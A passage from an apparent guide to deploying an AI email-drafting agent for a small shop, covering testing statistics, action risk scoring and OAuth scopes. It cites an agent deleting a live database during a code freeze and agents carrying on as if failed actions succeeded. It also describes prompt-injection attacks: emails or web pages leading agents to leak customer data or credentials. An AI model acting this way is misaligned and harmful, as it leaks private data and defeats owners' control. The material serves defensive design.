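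Injecting errors takes little code. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a tool simulator for training agents that adds rate limits and network failures to its answers. The shop's harness could make one order lookup in ten fail and delay another by a minute. The agent should then try again later or leave the question to the staff, but never invent a delivery date. Testing the lost-connection case requires the sandbox account, where the connector saves a real draft and the harness discards the reply. The harness should then check whether the draft exists before sending the request again.

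Read-only access lets the agent work with messy real data without changing it. But it requires a real credential and brings back the risks of private data and hidden instructions, so the checks in the previous section come first. If real lookups are combined with simulated drafts, a draft that the simulation reports as saved will never appear in the real mailbox. The owner shouldn't mistake the agent's confusion about this for a fault that would occur in live use.

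There is little evidence on how well a rehearsal with simulated tools predicts an agent's live behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) checked forecasts of misbehavior against about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, excluding traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The paper treats agents that rely heavily on tools as a separate and especially hard case, because the simulation also has to reproduce the state of outside systems.

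*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* includes a pilot that gave each model the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones. The researchers decided beforehand to treat results within 10 percentage points of each other as equivalent. The shop could make a similar comparison on a small scale by giving its agent the same delivery questions with the substitutes and then in the sandbox account, and comparing how many drafts contain a mistake. If the difference exceeds the margin the owner chose in advance, the substitutes need work before anyone relies on their results.

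## How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the shop has closed those gaps as far as it can, and the agent has drafted replies to 300 real messages in shadow mode without a mistake. Whether that is enough to connect the mailbox depends on what the owner wants to claim.

The owner can check some claims without statistics. For example, the rule against blind copies is ordinary code that treats the same request the same way every time, so the owner can test it case by case before handing over a credential. The owner can't test the model's choices this way, because nobody can list every message a customer might write and the model may answer the same message differently tomorrow. The owner can only sample the model's replies and estimate how often they go wrong.

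### What 300 clean runs rule out

Let p be the share of runs in which the agent makes a mistake. If the runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chances of another, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
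```

Cook (2010) explains this "rule of three" in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nobody has seen it fail.

For 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that fails more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

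*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. In a shop that gets 200 messages a day, a 1% rate means two failures a day. At the twenty questions a day assumed earlier, it means one every five days. The agent may be much better than that, but 300 runs are too few to show that. The busier shop would need about 18,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one failure a month, and the smaller one would need about 1,800.

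Each failure raises the number of runs needed. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For the shop's 1% limit at 95% confidence, one failure raises the number from about 300 to about 470.

The result also depends on how reliably the employee who checks the drafts notices wrong ones. If the employee notices only 60% of them, roughly the rate at which participants in Yan's study blocked unwanted actions, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs is about 1.7%.

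### Repeated success

Small failure rates add up. An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row (0.99^100) and a 13% chance of handling the busier shop's 200 messages without a failure.

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at one task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all k succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k is s^k. Pass^k matters more to the shop, because a customer who gets the wrong delivery date isn't helped if the agent would have got it right on another try.

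The two measures can differ widely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, with 20 attempts at each. Software checked whether the right records had changed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of tasks at least once and 10.9% all 20 times.

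With the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, Opus 5 would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. It got nearly half of the tasks right every time, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. A shop can find the kinds of message the agent handles badly and send them to staff. Random failures are harder to avoid. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never, and the owner could sort test messages the same way.

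About 80% of the failures Li and colleagues classified, averaged across the models, involved poor use of tools. Agents failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes continued as if the action had worked. Their tasks were harder than answering a delivery question, so the rates don't apply to the shop, but a failed order lookup could cause the same kind of mistake.

Smaller studies found similar inconsistency. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five repeats, but only 12 every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs on each of 500 coding tasks and criticises the common practice of reporting a score from a single run.

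Agents' overall reliability also improved only slightly over 24 months. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task and twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The gains were larger on simulated customer service than on general assistant work. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer service test, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

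### What breaks the calculation

Running 30 messages ten times each tells the shop less about how the agent handles customers than running 300 different messages once each, because repeats of the same message aren't independent tests. If each message either always works or always fails, the repeats add nothing and the limit on the failure rate is 3/30, or 10%. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks run 20 times each, treating all 400 runs as separate tasks understated the margin of error by a factor of about 2.9.

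Different messages can still share a hidden cause of failure. If they all come from a fortnight in which every parcel arrived on time, for example, a later carrier strike could make many replies wrong at once. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study what a record with no dangerous successes can prove about an agent. In one of their examples, a single hidden factor decides every attempt, and their bound no longer holds.

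**Rare but severe failures.** *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one model. A test of 300 runs would have had about a 2% chance of catching at least one. Missing a failure matters far more if the agent sends customers' addresses to a stranger than if it gives a vague reply. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. The owner should likewise count severe failures separately. The owner should also define them before the trial starts, because in the repeated-inference study the comparison between models changed with the definition of failure.

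If the owner edits the prompt after 200 clean runs, only the next 100 are evidence about the new version, and the limit rises to 3%. A new version can have a better average and still do worse on some cases. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on the 507 business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five business areas, but its observed rate fell on 126 tasks, though some of those drops were probably due to chance.

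Qi and colleagues recommend replaying past incidents and known attacks after every change to the model, its memory policy or its tools. Replays catch old mistakes that have come back, but they don't replace a new sample. Showing that a new prompt is slightly better takes even more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task coding test in which detecting a two-point improvement took about nine runs of the whole test, and detecting a one-point improvement took about 36.

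Letting the results decide when to stop makes a test easier to pass. Suppose the agent fails 1% of the time and the owner restarts the count after each failure. The agent will eventually produce 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average, without having improved. The problem is less obvious when the owner plans 300 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 470. On its own, a test that requires no failures in 300 runs, or at most one in 470, has about a 5% chance of passing this agent. Using the second test as a fallback for the first raises the chance to about 7.5%.

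The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many runs to do and how to respond to a failure. Other methods allow testers to stop early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents an upper limit on the chance of meeting a type of failure that testers haven't yet seen, which holds whenever they stop.

### Limiting the harm

An enforced limit on harm can make a higher failure rate acceptable. Suppose the harness allows 20 drafts a day, and the agent has no way to send mail. Even if every draft is wrong, the agent leaves at most 20 bad ones a day. The owner can confirm this by testing the limits, even if the model is unreliable. The sample then only has to show that the agent is good enough to be worth using.

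The rates below are examples of what an owner might accept, and the run counts follow from the rule of three:

| Action | Likely harm from one failure | Acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft that an employee reads | A few minutes of correction | 5% | 60 |
| Send a reply without review | A customer gets a wrong date | 0.5% | 600 |
| Issue a refund without review | The shop loses money | 0.01% | 30,000 |

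The first row holds only if the employee catches the mistake. If 5% of drafts are wrong and the employee misses 40% of those, 2% of customers get a wrong reply. A limit on drafts also doesn't protect the private messages the agent reads.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works on its own.

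How much a clean record proves also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a harmful task with four steps, where an agent has failed each step in all ten tests. If every failure sends the agent back to the first step, this record implies that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at a step. If the agent keeps its progress, that holds for only ten attempts. The shop starts a new run for each message, which probably helps unless the agent can pick up its earlier progress from the conversation.

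### Evidence from agents that run online services

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, reviewed agents that help engineers keep online services running. They grade evidence by the setting in which researchers tested the system. The last column applies their grades to the shop:

| Grade | Setting | What it can establish | The shop's equivalent |
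|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested design | The design is feasible | A plan on paper |
| E1 | A benchmark with prepared data | How accurate the system is compared with others | Made-up messages |
| E2 | A replay of real past cases | The same, on realistic data but with hindsight | Last year's messages |
| E3 | Shadow mode, a user study or deployment | People use the system | Shadow mode with current messages |
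| E4 | A controlled comparison in live use | Whether results improve, and at what cost | Live replies with and without the agent |

The review audits 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated problems with read-only access, and two could make changes. Of those two, Nissist had a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents (E3 evidence), while STRATUS, which can undo its own changes, had only benchmark results (E1). Neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

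None of the 22 worked at the level where a person approves each change, which is where the shop's agent would start, so the audit gives the shop no tested example to copy. The audit covers published research found by August 2026, in a different line of work, and companies may have better evidence that they haven't published.

The review found E4 evidence for only one system, Narya, which predates language-model agents. Narya predicts failures in cloud computing and chooses preventive actions from a small fixed set. Its developers compared outcomes in production over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues say this evidence is strong because the narrow range of actions made the results measurable. Limiting an agent to a single action, such as saving a draft, has the same advantage.

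They also hold that a claim should never go beyond the most realistic setting in which it was tested. By that standard, even 10,000 clean runs in shadow mode would leave the shop at E3. Only live use can show whether customers get better answers.

### Days, runs or risk

A trial of fixed length, such as two weeks, is easy to plan and includes weekends and busy days, but a shop with three questions a day would collect only 42 runs. Even if all were clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7%. A quiet period can also produce too few alarms to judge. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a twelve-day live trial of software meant to catch an agent's plausible-looking mistakes. The software raised no alarms, so the researchers could not calculate how often its alarms were right. They could conclude only that it had caused no disruption.

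If runs are independent, the number of clean runs puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but people often choose that number arbitrarily. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common rule of trusting an agent with an action after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence.

Taneja and Weber, whose company sells a control system for agents, instead derive the number of clean runs from the risk that the operator will accept. By their calculation, an operator's own stated policy would require 3 to 15 times as much evidence as the ten-approval rule does. In their system, 13 of 33 kinds of action are so severe that they always require approval, whatever the agent's record.

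Qi and colleagues also propose that an agent move to shadow mode or limited live use only if its rate of catastrophic events in simulation stays below a limit such as 0.1%. Showing that would take about 3,000 clean runs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, by analogy with certification in aviation. Both proposals are based on arithmetic and practice in other industries, rather than on a measured fall in incidents among AI agents.

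The shop can combine the three approaches by starting from the harm it can accept, working out the number of runs and adding a minimum duration. Before the trial, the owner might write down these conditions for the first live draft:

- All checks on the harness, network and credentials pass.
- The agent answers 300 different real messages in shadow mode without a severe failure, such as a refund promise or another customer's details.
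- No more than eight of the 300 drafts contain an ordinary mistake, which keeps the upper limit for such mistakes below 5%.
- The trial lasts at least two weeks and includes some late or missing parcels.
- The model, prompt, tools and rules stay the same throughout.
- A severe failure ends the trial. The owner finds the cause, fixes it and starts again with new messages, at most twice.

At twenty messages a day, a 300-message trial takes 15 days. Even with no severe failures, the trial could not rule out a severe failure rate of up to 1% of drafts. The shop can accept that risk for a first connection because the agent cannot send anything and an employee reads every draft, but not for an agent that answers customers on its own.

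## Which action should be connected first?

The owner has to choose the first live action before deciding how much evidence to collect, because the number of clean runs needed depends on the action. The choice should depend on what a mistake would do rather than on programming effort, which is about the same for saving a draft and sending an email.

### Scoring the options

The owner can compare actions by asking five questions about each and scoring the answers from 1 to 3.

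| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, with a click | Only if someone else cooperates | No |
| Who sees the effect? | Staff | One customer | Outsiders with no part in the conversation |
| What does one error usually cost? | A few minutes' work | A customer gets a wrong answer or none | Money or records |
| How fast do errors build up? | Each waits for a person before doing harm | Over days | Hundreds before anyone looks |
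| How does an error come to light? | In normal work | Someone has to go looking | The evidence is gone |

For the mailbox agent, reasonable scores might be:

| Action | Undo | Audience | Cost | Build-up | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Create a draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Add a label | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Send a reply | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
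| Issue a refund | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Delete a message permanently | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

These scores are judgments about one shop, and they count only an action's direct effects, which makes reading look safer than it is.

Labeling a message can be riskier than drafting a reply, because an employee reads a draft before sending it but nobody routinely checks labels. If the agent labels a message "answered" by mistake, the message may drop out of the staff's queue and the customer may get no reply. In Gmail, the inbox, spam and trash are also labels, so a tool that can change any label can hide a message. A shop that uses labels only for monthly statistics could score them lower and reasonably start with them.

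The totals are a poor guide to the riskier actions. Sending a reply and issuing a refund both total 12, although the failure rates suggested earlier allowed fifty times as many mistakes in replies as in refunds. Deletion scores 1 for audience, but a small audience hardly makes up for a lost record. The scores work better as a filter, with the owner first ruling out any action that has a 3 in any column. That leaves reading, drafts and labels, from which the owner picks the lowest total. Of the two that write something, drafts score lower.

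The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table leaves out likelihood because it depends on the agent as well as the action. The shop estimates likelihood in the shadow-mode trial.

### Effect tiers

UT Austin's slides offer a quicker method, which sorts actions into five tiers by consequence and reversibility. The last column below adds the shop's actions.

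| Tier | Examples in the slides | Default control | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read code, inspect logs | Automatic, with limited credentials | Read a message |
| Local reversible | Edit a working copy, run tests | Automatic, with a list of changes and a cleanup | Compose a reply inside the harness |
| Shared reversible | Open a draft pull request | Notify people | Create a draft, add a label |
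| External consequential | Send email, publish a grade | A person approves the exact action | Send a reply, issue a refund |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a master key | Two people, or an emergency procedure | Delete a message permanently |

The tiers are easier to apply than five scores but less precise, because they group drafts with labels and replies with refunds. They are most useful for deciding which control an action needs.

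Two actions with the same name can belong in different tiers. "Delete" might mean erasing a message permanently or moving it to Gmail's trash, where staff can restore it for 30 days. An action's tier also depends on the setting. In many projects, opening a draft pull request (a proposed change to shared code, marked as unfinished) starts automated tests and notifies colleagues, so people may react to it before its author can withdraw it.

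### Why a draft, and where that could fail

Creating a draft tests nearly everything the shop will need later. The connector uses a real credential, Gmail accepts or rejects a real request, and the harness reads the result back. An employee then corrects the text, and the owner can see from the corrections what the agent gets wrong. If the drafts are useless, staff can delete them and answer customers as before.

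This reasoning assumes that nothing happens to a draft until a person reads it, which could be wrong in several ways:

- A busy employee may press send without reading. The draft's cost should then have the same score as a sent reply.
- Other software may act on drafts. If the shop has an add-on that sends waiting drafts at a set time, for example, creating a draft amounts to sending an email. The owner can check by leaving a test draft addressed to the shop itself in the mailbox for a few days.
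- The credential that lets the agent save drafts may also allow it to send them.
- An employee may take the agent's draft for a colleague's half-finished reply and either trust it too much or leave the customer waiting. A label that marks the agent's drafts would help, if the harness rather than the agent adds it.

The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of draft, because a draft in a shared document may be visible to everyone with access as soon as the agent types it.

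### What the six agencies advise

In joint guidance from May 2026, six government agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They recommend deploying agents in phases, starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and reassessing the agents as threats change. Until security practices and tests mature, they advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

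Creating a draft is low-risk, as this advice recommends, but it is harder to call the task non-sensitive, because a support mailbox contains names, addresses and complaints. Read strictly, the advice means the shop shouldn't connect an agent to the mailbox at all. A more practical reading is that the agent should see as little of the mailbox as the job allows. The agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry.

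The agencies also describe how a harmless task can lead to a riskier one. In a hypothetical case similar to the shop's, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. An attacker compromises a scheduling add-on that nobody reviewed properly. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked at startup, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore want designers to prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into higher-risk work by itself. If the shop later builds a refund agent, it should run separately from the one that reads customers' email.

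The agencies suggest that, before adopting an agent, an organisation should consider whether it can reduce or eliminate the repetitive task. If most customers only want to know where their parcel is, a tracking link in the order confirmation might give them that information without an agent. The owner could try that first and see how many customers still ask.

### Is read-only a safe start?

Engineers often advise giving an agent read-only access first. This prevents many of the worst accidents, such as deleting the mailbox or promising a refund. But read-only access also has risks that the scores above don't include.

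One risk of letting the agent read messages is disclosure. Every message it reads goes to the model provider and usually into the shop's own log. If the agent reads a customer's medical excuse for a late return, removing its access the next day won't undo the disclosure.

Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, since anyone who knows the shop's address can send the agent instructions. With read-only tools, the damage may be limited to a bad answer, but the owner might later give the agent a write tool without reconsidering what it reads.

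Some read-only tools can also send information out. When an agent opens a web page, its request includes the page's address, which can contain data. An agent with a read-only mailbox tool and a read-only web tool could therefore pass a customer's details to whoever runs the website. Reading can also change the mailbox. Under IMAP, a standard that many mail programs use, fetching a message normally marks it as read unless the program asks otherwise. An employee who looks only at unread messages could then miss a customer's message.

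It still makes sense to connect reading first, but reading needs limits too. The separate program from shadow mode can keep passing the agent copies of selected messages, so the agent can't search the whole mailbox. The order lookup can be limited to the parcel's status and delivery date. The harness can also restrict lookups to orders under the sender's email address, so the agent never retrieves another customer's order.

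### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Simon Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

The danger arises because a model receives the owner's instructions, the customer's email and the results of tool calls as one long sequence, and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. If an attacker's email contains a request for other customers' details, the agent may look them up and send them. This attack requires access to private data, exposure to the attacker's text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them prevents it.

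Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. That is difficult when users combine tools from different suppliers, because so many tools can send data out. Even a tool that only loads images or shows links that a person might click can provide a route. Later in 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the full combination in Antigravity, Google's programming tool. As Willison describes it, text hidden in a web page led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

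Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned the argument into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

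Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. If a malicious email causes the shop's agent to delete a complaint, Meta's rule covers the attack, although it isn't the theft Willison describes because no data leaves the shop.

Meta's three solutions for an example email agent show why the shop ends up with drafts. The agent could read only messages from trusted senders, but the shop has to answer strangers. It could work without private data, but then it could explain the shop's delivery policy and not where a particular parcel is. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Of these options, only having a person check drafts lets the agent answer a stranger's question about an order.

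Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a misread delivery date.

By March 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) were applying the argument to whole sessions. They point out that the risk of an email search tool depends on which other tools the agent has. Some proposals at the time would have let tools declare that they read private data or return untrusted text. The software could then treat a session as contaminated once the agent had read untrusted text, and require approval for any later action that could send data out. Every session at the shop starts with a customer's email, so the shop can treat them all as contaminated without waiting for a standard.

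Having the agent write drafts for an employee to send only partly prevents data theft. If the attacker is the customer, the reply is supposed to go to them, so a rule against blind copies or unknown recipients doesn't help. If the agent includes another customer's address in the draft and the employee sends it, the attacker gets that address. Restricting the order lookup to the sender's own orders is a stronger defense, because the agent then can't retrieve other customers' orders.

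Opening a draft could also leak data. If the draft contains an image stored on an attacker's server, the employee's mail program may request that image, and the image's address could carry private details. The shop can avoid this by limiting drafts to plain text, with links only to its own website and its carriers' tracking pages.

### How often do injections succeed now?

Models have become much harder to manipulate. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. They cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was higher and varied widely between models:

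| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic published the comparison, so the result for OpenAI's model comes from a competitor. Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so 20% is probably too high for its current models.

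The 15-attempt figures matter more to the shop than the single-attempt ones, because anyone can send a support mailbox 15 emails. If the 2.0% rate applied to support mailboxes, someone who tried 15 times at each of 100 shops would succeed at about two of them.

Attacks on agents that use a web browser show how much the surrounding software contributes to security. The Decoder reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Scenarios written before a safeguard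 became public also can't show how attackers will adapt to it.

How well a model resists attacks can depend on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. These tests differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to measure improvement between models.

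The risk also depends on how an attack reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed rarely when attackers typed directly into the chat, but more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. A customer's email is outside content, so a good score against direct attacks is little evidence that the shop's agent will handle email safely.

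None of these tests used a small shop's mailbox, so their rates aren't forecasts for the owner's. Willison argued in 2025 that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because attackers can keep trying. The best models now resist more than 95% of attacks on these benchmarks, but any attack success rate above zero gives less assurance than leaving out the tool that sends mail. Better resistance to injection is a good reason to choose one model over another, but not to start with sending instead of drafts.

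### A tool's label is a claim

To score an action, the owner has to know what the tool does. MCP lets a tool's supplier attach four labels, called annotations, that indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. When the labels are missing, software using the tool should assume the worst on all four. Many suppliers omit them, and software varies in how strictly it applies these defaults.

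Some software skips the approval prompt for a tool labelled read-only, so a falsely labelled tool can delete files without anyone approving it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated July 28, therefore requires software to treat labels as untrusted unless the server (the program that provides the tools) is trusted.

An honest supplier can still label a tool incorrectly, and even a correct label can mislead. For example, the web reader described earlier only reads, but its requests can carry data out. The joint guidance also warns about tools' written descriptions, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

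The owner can test a tool's "read-only" label in a spare mailbox. They first record every message, label, draft, read mark and forwarding rule, then call the tool with both ordinary and odd arguments and compare the mailbox afterwards. Any difference shows that the label is wrong. If nothing changes, the result covers only the arguments the owner tried, so the owner can also run the tool with a credential that allows only reading. If the tool then fails, it may be trying to do more than read.

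Neither test shows what happens to the data. A connector on someone else's server could copy every message it reads without changing anything in the mailbox. The shop has to rely on the operator's reputation and contract to guard against that risk, or run the connector itself.

A label may also change after the owner has checked it. The specification allows a server to change its list of tools, and two servers can each offer a tool with the same name, such as "search". The harness should therefore save the server's address with each approved tool's name, description, arguments and labels, and refuse the tool if any of them changes. A supplier can also change a tool's code without changing its description, so the owner should repeat the mailbox test from time to time.

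## How is the first connection limited to one account and one action?

The connector needs a credential for the support mailbox before the agent can save its first real draft. Ideally, the credential would only allow saving drafts in that mailbox. Neither Gmail nor Microsoft's mail service offers a permission that narrow, so the shop has to use the closest one and add the missing limits itself.

The Replit deletion of July 2025 shows why these limits can't just be instructions. The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credential still gave it access to the live database. Permissions could have protected the live data even if the model had behaved the same way. If each database had needed its own credential, and the agent had held only the development one, the same command would have erased test data. Or if someone had removed write access to the live database until the freeze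 ended, the command would have failed with an error.

### From consent to token

Large mail services usually grant access through OAuth, a protocol that lets an app use an account without receiving its password. For the shop's Gmail account, it works like this:

1. The owner registers the connector with Google as an app and declares which scopes it may request. A scope is a named set of operations and data, such as reading messages.
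2. The connector opens Google's sign-in page in a browser and passes along the scopes it wants.
3. The owner signs in, reads the list of scopes and consents.
4. Google sends the browser back to the connector with a temporary code.
5. The connector exchanges the code for an access token, and sometimes for a refresh token as well.
6. Every later request to Gmail carries the access token. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.

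The third step also determines which mailbox the token opens. If the browser is still signed in to the owner's personal account, the agent gets the owner's private mail. The connector should therefore use its first request to check which account the token belongs to, and stop if it isn't the support address.

A Microsoft access token lasts about an hour, according to *Outlook Semantic MCP*, Unique's documentation for a commercial connector. But a refresh token lets the connector get new access tokens without asking anyone, so access continues long after that hour. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) report in *OAuthHub* that most providers end an app's access only after six months without use, and a few never do. An agent that checks for new messages every night would never reach that limit.

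The shop can run the first live session without a refresh token. With Microsoft, the connector does this by leaving "offline_access" out of the scopes it requests. The agent then loses access after about an hour, and the owner has to sign in again. Signing in that often would be tiresome every day, but on the first afternoon the expiry limits the exposure to about an hour if the owner forgets to switch the agent off.

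### What a draft permission really allows

In Google's list of Gmail scopes, the one for drafts is "gmail.compose", described as "Manage drafts and send emails." Google's reference page for sending an existing draft, last updated in April 2026, lists it as one of three scopes that are each enough to send. A token that the shop requests for saving drafts can therefore also send them, and it can manage drafts that employees have written.

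Microsoft divides the same operations differently. Apps reach its mail service through Microsoft Graph, a programming interface for Microsoft's online services. Microsoft's reference page for creating a draft reply, *message*, lists "Mail.ReadWrite" as the narrowest permission that works. Microsoft lists the same permission for deleting a message and for deleting one permanently. It requires a separate permission, "Mail.Send", for sending a draft.

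| Operation | Gmail with "gmail.compose" | Microsoft with "Mail.ReadWrite" |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft | Yes | Yes |
| Send a draft | Yes | No |
| Read customers' messages | No | Yes |
| Delete customers' messages | No | Yes, even permanently |
| Change the text of a received message | No | Yes, until December 31, 2026 |

The last row is about to change. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that apps will need a stronger permission to change the subject, body or recipients of messages that aren't drafts. "Mail.ReadWrite" will still cover drafts, and the announcement doesn't mention deletion.

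So a leaked Gmail token could send false promises to customers, while a leaked Microsoft token could expose or erase the whole mailbox without sending anything. Which is worse depends on the shop. A shop whose mailbox holds years of complaints and medical excuses might prefer the Gmail token, which can't read them. A narrower Microsoft permission doesn't seem to be coming soon. *Mail.Write permission granularity* (poiuytrez, 2021), a forum post asking Microsoft for a permission that only writes mail, still has the status "New" and no comments.

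Google's risk categories don't help much in choosing a scope, because Google ranks scopes by how much of a user's data they open up. It classes "gmail.compose" as restricted, its strictest category, and "gmail.send", which only allows sending, as sensitive, one step lower. An owner who simply picked the lower category would get an agent that can send email but can't save a draft.

Gmail has two partial alternatives. One is a scope for add-ons (small programs that run inside Gmail) that allows drafting and sending only while someone is using the add-on. The agent would prepare a reply when an employee opens a message and clicks a button, so it could do nothing overnight. The other is "gmail.insert", which allows adding messages to a mailbox but isn't among the scopes that allow sending a draft. With this scope, the connector could leave each suggested reply as an ordinary message for staff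 to copy. But copying is slow, and a faulty agent could insert messages that look as if customers wrote them.

### The agent's own account or someone else's?

An agent's permissions determine what it can do, and the identity it uses largely determines which accounts it can reach. Microsoft requires a user or an administrator to consent before an app gets any access. An app that acts for a signed-in user also can't open anything that user can't. For example, the Outlook connector described in Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* can reach a shared mailbox only if the signed-in user has access to it.

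| Identity | What a leaked token can reach | Whose name the service records |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's account | The owner's mail, and perhaps the shop's too | The owner's |
| The support account | The support mailbox | The account that staff also use |
| An account for the agent, with access to one shared mailbox | That mailbox and the agent's own empty one | The agent's |
| The app itself, with no user | Possibly every mailbox in the organisation | The app's |

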